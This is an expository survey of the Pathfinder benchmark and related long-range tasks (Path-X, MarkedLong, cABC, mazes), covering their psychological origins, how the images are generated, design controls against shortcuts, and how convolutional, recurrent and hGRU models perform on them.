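# Pathfinder and other long-range benchmark tasks for testing whether models capture distant dependencies

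## Distant dependencies and the models that must capture them

In the Pathfinder task, a neural network sees an image containing two small white circles and several curved, dashed lines, and must decide whether one of the lines connects the circles. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* to expose a weakness of convolutional networks, then the standard models for vision. In 2020 the Long Range Arena, a suite of six classification tasks for models that process long sequences, included a version of Pathfinder in which the model receives the pixels as one long sequence. The version with 16,384 pixels, called Path-X, became the standard hard test for long-sequence architectures.

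Yes and no are equally common answers, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model that stays at this chance accuracy of 50% has learned nothing useful about the task. Linsley and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 images, so a score of 51% is about six standard errors above chance, although it is useless in practice.

The two circles in a Pathfinder image sit at the ends of the same dashed line if the answer is "yes" and at the ends of different dashed lines if it is "no". A close-up of either circle looks the same in both cases, so no small patch of the image is enough to determine the answer. This is an example of a long-range dependency, where the right output depends on elements that are far apart in the input as the model receives it.

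The last part of that definition matters because neighbouring pixels in an image can be far apart in the sequence. If a model reads a 32 by 32 image row by row, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 steps apart. In a 128 by 128 image they are 128 steps apart, while the pixel to the right is still one step away. A line that runs ten pixels across the larger image covers 10 steps of the sequence, and the same line turned upright covers 1,280. The length of the dashed line is a separate quantity, because a long line can curl round until its ends almost meet. Linsley and colleagues set the difficulty by this length. Their three datasets have lines of 6, 9 and 14 short bars, or paddles, all in images of 150 by 150 pixels.

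### How information crosses a distance

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A unit in the first layer combines only the pixels under its filter, say a patch of 3 by 3. A unit in the second layer combines 3 by 3 first-layer units, and so depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. If the filters are *k* pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, then after *n* layers the receptive field is 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) pixels wide. With 3-pixel filters, it takes 75 layers for one unit to cover the width of a 150-pixel image. Real networks need far fewer because they use wider filters or shrink the image between layers. But covering longer distances still takes more layers, and Linsley and colleagues argued that adding layers is an inefficient way to do it. To solve the task, a unit whose receptive field includes both circles also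 needs weights that separate connected from unconnected circles, for every shape the line might take.

A recurrent network processes one element at a time and keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step. If the first element is to affect an answer given after the last, some trace of it has to survive every update in between. Training has the same problem in reverse. The usual method, backpropagation through time, carries the error signal back from the answer through all the steps, and each step rescales it. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.99, then 37% of it is left after 100 steps, about 0.004% after 1,000, and roughly one part in 10⁷¹ after the 16,384 steps of Path-X. This vanishing gradient problem leaves the network with practically no information about what to do differently at the early steps. Gates that control what enters and leaves the state help, but Tiezzi,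 Casoni and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, put the practical limit of these older recurrent networks at a few thousand steps.

In a transformer, any two positions can exchange information within a single layer. Self-attention computes a weight for every pair of positions, and these weights determine how much each position draws from each of the others. Distance adds no extra steps, so the signal does not fade along the way. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 1,024 pixels has about one million pairs and a sequence of 16,384 pixels has about 268 million, so 16 times the length means 256 times the work. The model also has to learn which few of these connections matter.

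A state space model also carries a state from step to step, but its update is linear. If the update's parameters are also the same at every step, the recurrence can be computed as one long convolution, which avoids working through the sequence step by step during training.

Each of these designs has an inductive bias, meaning that the design itself makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A convolutional network is built to combine nearby pixels, which is a reasonable start for linking one paddle to the next. A transformer that receives a 128 by 128 image as a single row of pixels must learn from examples that pixels 500 and 628 are neighbours.

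To compare designs, researchers usually train models from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the task's own labels. If a model has already been trained on other data, its score reflects that data as well as its design. Linsley and colleagues trained deep residual networks, a standard type of convolutional network, from scratch on 900,000 images per dataset. But a model trained this way may fail even if its design could represent the solution, because the labels provide too little to learn from. Each Pathfinder label is a single yes or no for a whole image and doesn't show where the line runs.

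### Why researchers build artificial tests

Natural images are a poor test for this weakness. Linsley and colleagues pointed out that convolutional networks detected contours in photographs about as well as people do but had trouble with the much plainer Pathfinder images. Photographs contain many local clues, so a model can detect contours well in them without relating distant points.

The designer of an artificial task knows the right answer for certain, because the designer's program drew the image. The designer can also block obvious shortcuts. Every Pathfinder image contains two main paths and some shorter ones as clutter, whatever the answer, so counting lines doesn't help. Memorising shapes doesn't help much either, because the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with path length.

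Finally, they can adjust the distance and see when a model starts to fail. In Pathfinder, however, Linsley and colleagues lengthened the distractors along with the main paths, since each distractor has a third as many paddles as a main path. A drop in accuracy from 6 paddles to 14 could therefore come from the longer path, the longer distractors, or both.

Researchers tested recurrent networks on distant dependencies long before Pathfinder. In the adding problem, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used in their 1997 paper on long short-term memory (a recurrent network with gates), the network reads a long list of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked numbers. In the copying problem, which later authors usually trace to the same paper, the network reads a few symbols followed by a long stretch of blanks, and must then reproduce the symbols.

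Both problems have known answers and an adjustable gap, but the gap contains only filler, so the network just has to remember a few items until they are needed. In Pathfinder, the answer depends on the stretch between the two circles. If one section of the line bends away to a different endpoint, the answer changes, even though both circles look exactly the same. Pathfinder therefore tests whether a model can combine evidence from many points along the line. A model could be good at this and bad at remembering something for a long time, or the reverse.

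### Curve tracing in people

The idea for Pathfinder came from experimental psychology. In 1986 Pierre Jolicoeur, Shimon Ullman and Marilyn Mackay showed people two winding curves and two Xs, and asked whether the Xs lay on the same curve. Marks farther apart along a curve also tend to be farther apart on the screen, so the experiment kept the straight-line distance between the Xs constant, as Jolicoeur and Ingleton (1991) describe in *Size invariance in curve tracing*. One X always appeared where the person was already looking, and the other appeared where a curve crossed an invisible circle centered on the first. Only the distance along the curve varied, in four steps.

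People took longer to answer "same" when the distance along the curve was longer. This held whether the display stayed up for 2.5 seconds or disappeared after 250 milliseconds, and the apparent tracing speed was the same in both conditions. That makes eye movements an unlikely explanation, and the experimenters concluded that people follow the curve internally.

Jolicoeur and Ingleton then asked what "distance" means in this task. They used the same design with dots in place of the Xs, and showed each pattern at two sizes, one double the other. In the first experiment, 32 students each completed 512 trials. The dots were 2, 4, 6 or 8 degrees of visual angle apart along the curve on the small patterns, and 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the large ones. Pattern size made little or no difference to how much time each step in distance added. If people had traced the curve at a fixed speed, each step would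 have added twice as much time on the large patterns.

Their explanation was that people trace faster when other curves are far away because they can take in a larger piece of the curve at once without slipping onto the wrong one. An earlier experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues supports this. People judged whether two dots lay on the same straight line in a field of parallel lines, and the distance between the dots slowed them down more when the lines were closer together. So for people, too, physical distance alone doesn't determine how long tracing takes.

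These experiments used continuous curves, but the direct model for Pathfinder, a 2010 study by Roos Houtkamp and Pieter Roelfsema that Linsley and colleagues cite as its source, used strings of separate elements. In *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision*, Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011) explain that vision scientists already used the word "pathfinder" for displays in which one string of aligned elements lies hidden among elements that point in random directions. People find that string quickly, and it seems to pop out of the background. Houtkamp and Roelfsema instead used displays with *two* aligned strings and asked about particular elements on them. Both strings were equally well aligned, so people could not answer from alignment alone. Reaction time rose linearly with the number of elements that people had to link, and it did so too when closeness or shared colour held the strings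 together.

Roelfsema and Houtkamp put these delays at tens of milliseconds for short continuous lines and hundreds for long ones. Recordings from monkeys suggest where the delays come from. The animals had to look at the start of one curve and then move their eyes to the circle at its far end, ignoring a second curve. Neurons in the primary visual cortex first responded about 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, equally to both curves. Only after about 140 milliseconds did the response to the correct curve become stronger, and this increase arrived later at points farther along the curve. It took 50 milliseconds on average to pass from one neuron's receptive field to the next non-overlapping one.

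Roelfsema and Houtkamp read these results as evidence for two kinds of grouping. The first is fast and works across the whole image at once, but only for feature combinations that some neuron is already tuned to. There are far more possible curves than neurons, so an unfamiliar curve needs the second, slower kind, which links elements one after another. If element 1 belongs with element 2, and 2 with 3, then 1 belongs with 3. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016) extended this account from thin curves to filled shapes in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*.

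Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, later tested both people and models on Pathfinder images. They flashed the images at human participants, who had 800, 1,050 or 1,300 milliseconds to answer "same" or "different".

The human data show how people handle curves they have never seen before, so they don't establish that a network must also trace the line one paddle at a time. Roelfsema and Houtkamp themselves expect that, with enough practice, the fast process can take over a task that at first needed the slow one. A network that trains on 900,000 Pathfinder images gets a great deal of practice. It might learn to recognise connected lines in some other way, and accuracy on more images of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

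Testing on curves longer than any in the training set is a better check, because a model that has learned a rule for getting from one piece of the line to the next can keep applying it. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) built a recurrent network around this idea in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*. Activity spreads along the target curve at four spatial scales, with large steps where there is room and small ones where a distractor is close. They trained the spreading part of the network by trial and error, with a reward for each correct choice as the only feedback. After training on short curves, the network could trace longer ones.

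## How a Pathfinder image is made

A program draws every Pathfinder image from random numbers, and Linsley and colleagues describe it step by step in the supplement to their 2018 paper. Six parameters control the result:

- *k*, the number of paddles in each main path
- *l* and *d*, the length and thickness of a paddle in pixels
- *m*, the margin between neighbouring paddles in pixels
- *c*, the continuity, which limits how sharply a path can bend
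- *r*, the radius of a circle that helps to position the paths and never appears in the picture

The three datasets use 6, 9 and 14 for *k*. The supplement's list defines the other five parameters without giving their values.

### Growing the main paths

The program starts with a black canvas and picks a random position for the invisible circle. It runs a line through the circle's center at a random angle. The line crosses the circle at two opposite points, which are always 2*r* apart. At each point, the program places the first paddle of one main path in a random orientation.

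Next the program lengthens both paths in alternation, one paddle at a time. For each new paddle it first chooses an orientation. If θᵢ is the new orientation and Δθ is the turn from the previous paddle, the rule is

*P*(θᵢ) = max(cos(*c*Δθ), 0) / *Z*

The cosine is largest at zero, so the path is most likely to continue straight. The probability falls as the turn gets sharper and reaches zero when *c*Δθ is 90°. With *c* = 1 the path can turn by up to 90° from one paddle to the next, and with *c* = 2 by up to 45°. Half of all turns are smaller than 30° divided by *c*, which is 15° for *c* = 2.

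*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Linsley and colleagues give it as 2, which is correct for *c* = 1, but in general it is 2/*c*, the area under the central hump of the cosine. The error is harmless because *Z* only rescales the curve and doesn't change the relative likelihood of different turns. The formula also makes sense only for the central hump. The cosine becomes positive again further out, so with *c* = 4 the formula, taken literally, would allow turns of up to 22.5°, forbid those between 22.5° and 67.5°, and then allow sharper ones.

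Longer paths also wind more, because small turns add up. With *c* = 2, a single turn has a standard deviation of about 20°. If the turns were independent, the direction of the last paddle relative to the first would have a standard deviation of about 55° for a path of nine paddles and 71° for a path of 14.

The continuity parameter *c* also greatly affects the variety of shapes. Doubling it halves the range of every turn. A nine-paddle path has eight turns, so the number of possible shapes shrinks by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. For a 14-paddle path, the factor is 2¹³, or 8,192.

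Once the program has set the new paddle's orientation, it positions the paddle so that lines extended from the old and new paddles meet *m* pixels from the end of each. The gap between the paddles is therefore 2*m* pixels where the path is straight and about 1.85*m* pixels at a 45° bend.

If the new paddle comes within *m* pixels of another paddle, the program rejects it and draws another. To check this, it thickens the paddles by *m* pixels on every side and looks for overlaps. But two thickened paddles overlap whenever the originals are less than 2*m* apart, so the minimum distance may be 2*m* instead of the *m* that the supplement states.

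The difference affects how hard the paths are to follow. If the minimum is *m*, a paddle from another path can be closer than the next paddle of the same path, and a model has to use direction to choose between them. If it is 2*m*, the next paddle of the same path is nearly always the closest one. A model could then trace the line by joining each paddle to its nearest neighbours without using alignment, though it would still have to follow the whole chain.

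### Adding the distractors and the circles

Distractor paths grow by the same rules, except that each starts at its own random position. Each distractor has *k*/3 paddles, and the program adds distractors until the image has 150 paddles in total.

For *k* = 9, the two main paths use 18 paddles, and the remaining 132 make 44 distractors of three paddles each. For *k* = 6, the main paths use 12 paddles, and the remaining 138 make 69 distractors of two paddles each.

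The arithmetic doesn't work out for *k* = 14, because a third of 14 is 4.67 and the remaining 122 paddles don't divide evenly into groups of four or five. Either 30 distractors of four paddles or 24 of five would bring the total to 148. Either way, images with longer main paths have fewer, longer distractors, so the three datasets also differ in the number of distractors.

Finally, the program adds the two white circles, both on the same main path for "yes" or one on each main path for "no". Only the placement of the circles depends on the answer, so erasing them would leave no way to tell "yes" images from "no" images.

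### Which shortcuts the design blocks

With only one main path, the second circle in a "no" image would have to go on empty background or on a distractor. A model could then answer by looking for a lone circle or for a long path with a bare end. Two main paths prevent this because every image then has four long-path ends, two with circles and two without, whatever the answer.

Because every image has a total of 150 paddles, a model can't use the amount of white in the image as a cue. Drawing the two main paths in alternation keeps their typical shapes similar. If the program finished one path before starting the other, the second would have to bend around the first. The program draws the distractors last, in whatever space remains, which may make them more crooked than the main paths. This could help a model pick out the main paths, but not work out which circles go together.

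The invisible circle controls the distance between the white circles used as markers. If the two main paths could start anywhere, they would often be on opposite sides of the image, and the markers would tend to be much farther apart in "no" images. A model could then get many answers right just by measuring that distance.

However, starting the paths close together only reduces this cue. Suppose one white circle is always at the starting end of a path and the other at a far end. Let *S*² be the average squared distance from the start of a path to its far end. In a "yes" image, the average squared distance between the white circles is *S*². In a "no" image, the far end belongs to the other path, which starts 2*r* away in an unrelated direction, so the average is *S*² + 4*r*². This calculation ignores the effects of the image border and of rejected paddles. The white circles are therefore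 still somewhat farther apart in "no" images, and the difference is small only if 2*r* is small compared with the span of a path.

It would be worse if the program put both white circles at starting ends, because they would then be roughly 2*r* apart every time, and that distance alone would be strong evidence for "no". The written description specifies only that each path gets a circle at its end, not how the program chooses between the two ends.

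Linsley and colleagues justify these controls by reasoning from the design, without testing each one separately. Their models with a single feature-extraction layer stayed at chance on the 9- and 14-paddle images, which is some indirect evidence that the controls work. The standard versions of these models process the image in windows of at most 26 by 26 pixels and then keep only the strongest response from anywhere in the image, so they could have used a local cue, such as a telltale path end, if one had been available.

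But these models had no good way to measure the distance between two circles, so their failure is weak evidence about whether that distance helps predict the answer. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on only the circles' coordinates. If it scored clearly above 50%, the positions alone would give information about the answer.

### When the picture contradicts the label

The program bases the label on the path it marked, so it should record the correct answer, but the picture can still be misleading. The spacing rule keeps paddles apart, but the published rules don't prevent the end of one main path from lining up with the end of the other, one normal gap away. If the white circles are at the two remaining ends, the paddles will form an unbroken dashed line between them, and the label will be "no". A distractor that happens to bridge the space between the main paths would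 have the same effect.

Linsley and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but high model accuracy limits how often it can. If the label contradicts the picture in a fraction *a* of images, a model that traces the lines perfectly will score 1 − *a*. If the picture is instead undecidable in a fraction *a* of images, the model can guess on those and will score about 1 − *a*/2.

The best models in the 2018 paper came close to perfect accuracy on all three datasets, so images with contradictory labels or no clear answer must be rare there. For Path-X, the dataset listing for *Pathfinder-X2* (2023) cites a score of 97% by a model from Meta. At that score, at most about 3% of the images could have contradictory labels, or about 6% could be undecidable, since a model would guess about half of those correctly. The true figures could be far lower, because some of the errors are presumably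 the model's own.

### The smaller images of the Long Range Arena

*Long Range Arena* generated new Pathfinder images with a script, at several levels of difficulty, according to its documentation. The files for the 32 by 32 version are in three folders, one labeled "baseline" and two with contour lengths of 9 and 14. A comment in the loading code instead describes difficulty as the number of distractor paths. Under the 2018 rules, contour length and the number of distractor paths would change together. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same difficulty level.

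Papers also give different numbers of images. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* gives 160,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. This fits the loading code, which takes the first 80% of the files for training. Another figure is 600,000 training images. Three levels with 200,000 images each would total 600,000, so the larger number probably covers all levels and splits.

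The small format makes it harder to draw a clear picture. A 150-by-150 image has 22,500 pixels, or 150 for each of its 150 paddles. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024, so the same 150 paddles would have fewer than seven pixels each, including the black space around them. The small images therefore need fewer paddles, or much smaller and blurrier ones.

Shrinking a 150-pixel image to 32 pixels makes any gap narrower than 4.7 pixels less than one pixel wide, so black gaps turn grey or disappear. This makes the task easier when the gaps are within a path, because the dashes merge into a continuous line and the model no longer has to work out which ones belong together. But losing a gap between two paths can create a false connection.

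The shorter distances also make local cues more useful. A 9 by 9 pixel window covers the same share of a 32 by 32 image as a window of about 42 by 42 covers of the original. The one-layer models failed on the original images with windows of 26 pixels, so their failure doesn't rule out local shortcuts in the small images. Relying on the 32 by 32 version as a test of distant dependencies would require repeating the check on those images. Path-X images are 128 by 128 pixels, close to the original size, so the problem should be much milder there.

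### Longer paths and related tasks

Other researchers have changed the path length, the question or the type of answer. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) trained models on paths of 9, 14 and 18 paddles. They reserved images with 21 and 24 paddles for testing. If the distractors are still a third as long as the path, they grow from six paddles in the 18-paddle images to eight in the 24-paddle images, so both the paths and the distractors are longer than those seen in training.

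Veerabadran and colleagues also tested their models on mazes from an earlier dataset by Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues. Each image shows the walls, the open squares, the start and the end, and the model has to mark every pixel of the route between them. They count a maze as solved only if all the pixels are right, so a model can't get half the mazes right by guessing, as it can with Pathfinder images. The training labels also show the whole route. They trained the models on grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 squares and kept grids of 19 by 19 and 25 by 25 for testing.

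*Learning compact generalizable neural representations supporting perceptual grouping* (Veerabadran and de Sa, 2020) introduced MarkedLong, in which the model judges length instead of connection. Each image contains one path of 18 bars and three paths of 12, plus a few distractors of six bars. The four main paths each start in a different quarter of the image. One of their 54 bars is red and the rest are white, and the model must say whether the red bar belongs to the longest path. The red bar can be anywhere along its path, so the model may have to follow the path in both directions and then judge how long it is.

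MarkedLong paths are also more tangled than those in Pathfinder. The program draws a chain of short segments, with a random turn of up to 45° at each joint, and then leaves out every second segment to make the gaps. Two joints separate each bar from the next, so consecutive bars can differ in direction by up to 90°. Starting the paths in different quarters makes crossings less common but doesn't prevent them. At a crossing, a model can't rely on closeness to work out which of the nearby bars continues the path.

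Veerabadran and de Sa rendered 100,000 images for each answer, then flipped them horizontally and vertically to bring the dataset to 800,000. The flipped images give a model something new to learn from, but they repeat the same arrangements of paths, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

Pathfinder-X2 uses dashed paths again, in a much larger image. Only one path has a circle at its tip, and the model must mark all of that path's pixels. As with the mazes, the output shows where a model lost the path.

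| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Number of images | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, Linsley and colleagues | 150 × 150 | 1,000,000 per path length | Yes or no |
| Long Range Arena Pathfinder, *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* | 32 × 32 | 200,000 | Yes or no |
| Pathfinder with longer paths, Veerabadran and colleagues | 160 × 160 | 800,000 per training length, 100,000 per test-only length | Yes or no |
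| Mazes, Veerabadran and colleagues | 24 × 24 and 36 × 36 for training, 44 × 44 and 56 × 56 for testing only | 60,000 per training size | All pixels of the route |
| MarkedLong, Veerabadran and de Sa | 256 × 256 | 800,000, including flipped copies | Yes or no |
| *Pathfinder-X2* | 512 × 512 | 200,000 | All pixels of the marked path |

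## Convolutional and recurrent vision models on Pathfinder

Linsley and colleagues trained every model separately on each of the three path lengths, with 900,000 training images and 100,000 test images per length. They trained each model five times and reported the run with the highest test accuracy. With so many test images, choosing the best of five runs hardly inflates the score, but it hides how often training failed, because a model that learned the task once and stayed at chance four times looks as good as one that learned it every time.

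The study also measured how quickly each model learned by testing it after every 1,000 batches of 32 images and averaging the accuracies. This average is called the area under the learning curve. A model that stays at 50% accuracy for the first half of training and then jumps to 100% averages 75%.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network passes information through each layer once. Linsley and colleagues built 15 small feedforward networks with the same first and last stages. The first stage has 25 filters, most of which respond to lines at a particular angle. The last stage takes the strongest response anywhere in the image and converts it into a yes or no. Between these stages are one, three or five convolutional layers, with kernels 10, 15 or 20 pixels wide. Some variants use kernels with gaps, which cover a wider area, and others use an operation that lets every position in a layer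 interact with every other.

The one-layer models handled 6-paddle paths but fell to chance at 9 and 14. With three layers, all but the one with the smallest kernels learned the 9-paddle paths. Even with five layers, only the model with 20-pixel kernels came close to solving the 14-paddle paths. The variants that brought in more context showed the same pattern.

These small networks seem to need a receptive field that holds most of the path. If none of the layers shrinks the image, a three-layer model with 10-pixel kernels has a receptive field 34 pixels wide. It failed on 9-paddle paths, while the same model with 15-pixel kernels and a 49-pixel receptive field succeeded. On 14-paddle paths, a five-layer model with a 77-pixel receptive field failed and one with a 102-pixel receptive field nearly succeeded.

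Linsley and colleagues then tried much larger networks and trained them for four passes through the data instead of two. Of three residual networks (ResNets) with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the deepest solved the 14-paddle paths. A fully convolutional network, a SegNet and a U-Net, all designed to label every pixel of a photograph, also succeeded. These three networks first shrink the image, so that each unit covers a wide area, and then enlarge the result. The U-Net also has shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

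The table compares these networks with the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU), the recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues designed for the task. The parameter counts for the reduced networks are derived from those of the full-size networks.

| Model | Parameters, as a multiple of the hGRU's | Result on 14-paddle paths |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU, 8 steps | 1 | Solved |
| One-layer convolutional models | About 1 | Chance |
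| Five-layer model with 20-pixel kernels | At most 10 | Nearly solved |
| U-Net, reduced to a tenth | About 35 | Not solved |
| U-Net, reduced to a fifth | About 70 | Solved |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | Solved |
| U-Net | Over 350 | Solved |
| SegNet | 400 | Solved |
| 152-layer ResNet, reduced to half | About 500 | Not solved |
| 152-layer ResNet | Nearly 1,000 | Solved |

Size alone doesn't explain who succeeds. The half-size ResNet failed with about seven times as many parameters as the smallest successful U-Net.

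### How the hGRU works

The hGRU imitates the horizontal connections of the visual cortex, which link neurons in the same area that respond to different parts of the visual field. It is a recurrent network that keeps a state for every pixel and updates all the states together several times while the image stays the same.

Let *X* be the response of the 25 first-stage filters at every pixel, and *H* the current state, which also has 25 numbers per pixel. A kernel *W*, 15 pixels wide, carries information between neighbouring positions. Leaving out constant offsets, one step works like this, where ∗ means convolution and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1:

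1. A gate, *G*₁ = σ(*U*₁ ∗ *H*), turns each part of the old state up or down.
2. In the inhibition stage, *C*₁ = *W* ∗ (*G*₁*H*) collects the gated state from up to seven pixels away on each side. The network uses it to reduce the image signal: *A* = tanh(*X* − *C*₁(α*H* + μ)).
3. In the excitation stage, *C*₂ = *W* ∗ *A* collects the remaining activity of the neighbours. This gives a proposed new state, *P* = tanh(κ*A* + β*C*₂ + ω*AC*₂).
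4. A second gate, *G*₂ = σ(*U*₂ ∗ *A*), mixes the old state with the proposal: the new *H* is η[(1 − *G*₂)*H* + *G*₂*P*].

The Greek letters in the formulas for *A*, *P* and *H* are learned weights. The term ω*AC*₂ multiplies a pixel's activity by that of its neighbours, so it is large only where both are strong. This can help activity spread along a row of paddles without spilling onto the empty background. Accuracy fell when Linsley and colleagues removed either the multiplicative or the additive terms. After training on Pathfinder, the kernels tended to strengthen activity along the same line and weaken it at right angles.

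An ordinary gated recurrent unit with the same kernel size and eight steps did worse than the hGRU. Giving it a second convolution per step helped on 6-paddle paths but not on longer ones, so the hGRU's advantage doesn't come only from having two stages.

Linsley and colleagues tested versions of the hGRU with 4, 6 and 8 steps. Four steps were enough for 6-paddle paths, six for 9-paddle paths and eight for 14-paddle paths. They compared this increase with the way people take longer to trace longer curves. The match is suggestive, but three settings give only a coarse estimate of the minimum number of steps needed. Five might have been enough for 9-paddle paths, or seven for 14-paddle paths.

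The extra steps do more than widen the hGRU's receptive field. *W* acts twice per step, so information can travel 14 pixels further with each step after the first. By the sixth step, a unit in the middle of the image has a receptive field wider than the image, but the hGRU needed eight steps to solve the 14-paddle paths. The 4-step version has a receptive field of about 105 pixels and didn't solve the 9-paddle paths, which a three-layer feedforward model solved with a receptive field of 49 pixels. The hGRU has to use the same weights at every step, so it presumably needs the extra steps to do the grouping.

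### Ability and efficiency

Several feedforward networks in Linsley and colleagues' experiment solved Pathfinder at every path length, so a network doesn't need recurrent connections to solve the task. The experiment does support the claim that the recurrent hGRU is more efficient, since it succeeded with far fewer parameters and, in most comparisons, learned from fewer examples. Linsley and colleagues went further, concluding that long-range dependencies generally strain convolutional networks and that very deep networks succeed by brute force.

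The hGRU has far fewer parameters than its successful rivals. Its main kernel has about 73,000 independent weights, because Linsley and colleagues constrained it to treat each pair of channels symmetrically. However, most of the rivals were standard networks that engineers had sized for photographs, and the U-Net still worked at a fifth of its original size.

The hGRU has few parameters but needs a lot of computation, because it uses *W* 16 times at every pixel over eight steps. If it keeps the full 150 by 150 resolution, that takes about 50 billion multiplications per image, compared with 2 billion for a one-layer feedforward model with a similar number of weights. The standard 152-layer ResNet needs about 11 billion for a larger, 224 by 224 image.

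Linsley and colleagues use learning curves to answer the objection that other networks also solved the task. On 14-paddle paths, the hGRU learned faster than the 152-layer ResNet, the SegNet and the fully convolutional network. These three networks trained for longer, which if anything hides part of the gap when accuracy is averaged over training. For example, a model that stays at chance for one pass through the data and then jumps to perfect accuracy averages 75% over two passes and 87.5% over four. But the U-Net learned nearly as quickly as the hGRU, so slow learning isn't a general property of feedforward networks. All the models also started from the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

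Later experiments further weaken the argument from learning speed. Veerabadran and de Sa compared V1Net, their small recurrent network, with two ResNets of 18 and 50 layers and the 16-layer VGG-16, all trained from scratch on 9-paddle paths. The three larger networks were about as accurate as V1Net and learned about as fast, though they had about 1,000 times as many parameters. A plain seven-layer convolutional network also came close in accuracy.

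They then tested whether what a network had learned on MarkedLong, their task of finding the longest of several paths, transferred to Pathfinder. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the output layers and some normalization settings. The plain convolutional networks with up to seven layers failed, even where they had learned MarkedLong. The recurrent V1Net passed, as did the larger feedforward networks, VGG-16 and the two ResNets, so both kinds of network had learned something reusable about contours.

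*Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, by Kim and several of the researchers who created Pathfinder, used only 60,000 images per path length and held out a tenth of them for evaluation. The 50-layer ResNet solved the 14-paddle paths with the remaining 54,000 images, though it had failed with 900,000 in 2018.

The training procedure probably accounts for much of this reversal. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates with five random starts each and kept the best of the 20 runs. They allowed up to 48 passes through the data, but the dataset was so small that this came to at most 2.6 million image presentations, compared with 3.6 million in 2018. Since the 50-layer ResNet succeeded with less training on fewer different images, its earlier failure seems to reflect training that missed a good solution more than a limit of its design. The U-Net, by contrast, solved the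 14-paddle paths in 2018 but struggled with the smaller dataset.

### Lateral and top-down connections

Kim and colleagues also asked which kind of recurrent connections a network needs. Lateral connections, which they call horizontal, link different positions in the same layer, as in the hGRU. Top-down connections carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. Units in later layers cover larger parts of the image, so they can respond to a whole object and then influence how earlier layers process its parts.

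They built a network with both types of connection and made other versions by disabling one or both. To separate the effects of the two types, they needed a second task in which following a line would work poorly. In this task, cluttered ABC (cABC), each image shows two overlapping letters and two white markers, and the network must decide whether both markers are on the same letter.

The program that draws cABC images makes local detail unreliable by stretching, rotating and warping the letters, converting them into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, and then shifting the blocks slightly. Where two letters cross, a model that only follows the strokes can easily move from one letter to the other. Knowing the shapes of letters helps to separate them. In Pathfinder, by contrast, the paths have no familiar overall shape, but neighbouring paddles line up.

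| Network | Pathfinder, all lengths | cABC, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral and top-down connections | Solved | Solved |
| Lateral connections only | Solved | Not solved |
| Top-down connections only | Not solved | Solved |
| Neither | Not solved | Not solved |
| ResNet, 18 layers | Not solved | Solved |
| ResNet, 50 layers | Solved | Not solved |
| ResNet, 152 layers | Solved | Not solved |
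| U-Net | Not solved | Solved |

cABC seems to be difficult because its letters overlap. When Kim and colleagues kept the letters apart or drew them in different shades of grey, every network they tested could solve the task. The recurrent networks also depended on running for several steps. With one step instead of eight, the lateral network failed on Pathfinder and the top-down network failed on cABC.

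However, the lateral and top-down versions also differ in depth and resolution, which could explain part of the difference in their results. Without top-down connections, the network's deeper layers no longer contribute to the answer, so the lateral version is a much shallower network that works at full resolution. The top-down version keeps the deeper layers, which work on a shrunken image.

The ResNet results on cABC depend partly on the amount of training data. With four times as many images, the 50-layer ResNet solved the hardest version, while the 152-layer one still failed. Widening the 18-layer ResNet to about as many parameters as the 50-layer one improved its accuracy on Pathfinder, but it still did far worse than the 50-layer one. No feedforward network in the study learned both tasks from the original datasets.

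Kim and colleagues compared the networks with 648 people, half on each task, who answered under time pressure. People's accuracy didn't drop significantly as the tasks got harder. For the hardest images, the researchers correlated the share of people who answered each image correctly with the network's output. They divided this correlation by an estimate of how well two groups of people agree, so a score of 1 would mean that the network predicts people's answers as well as other people do.

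On Pathfinder, the lateral network scored 0.72 and the network with both types of connection scored 0.62. The 152-layer ResNet scored 0.43 and the 50-layer one 0.23, although both had solved the task. Correcting for differences in accuracy did not change the order. Kim and colleagues call these numbers explained variance, but by their description they are ratios of correlations. Explained variance is usually the square of such a ratio, which would be about 0.52 for the lateral network and 0.18 for the 152-layer ResNet.

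On cABC, too, the recurrent networks matched people better, with scores of 0.54 and 0.63 against 0.32 for the U-Net and 0.25 for the 18-layer ResNet. This is evidence that the same images are hard for recurrent networks and people, which accuracy alone could not show. It is weaker evidence that they use the same method, because a feature such as two paths running close together could make an image hard for many different methods.

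### Paths longer than those in training

Running a recurrent network for more steps could in principle let it follow a longer path, but Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) found in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* that it can also ruin the network's output. In their version of Pathfinder, the image has one marker and the network must label every pixel of the marked path. The score was the area shared by the labelled pixels and the true path, divided by the total area they cover.

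An hGRU trained for six steps on 14-paddle paths scored 0.98. A feedforward version with separate weights for each step had three times as many parameters but scored 0.78. The hGRU's labels, read out after every step, showed the labelled area growing along the path. This is more direct evidence of step-by-step grouping than the link between path length and step count in the 2018 experiment. The six-step result also shows that 14 paddles don't always require eight steps, at least with different labels and a different training procedure.

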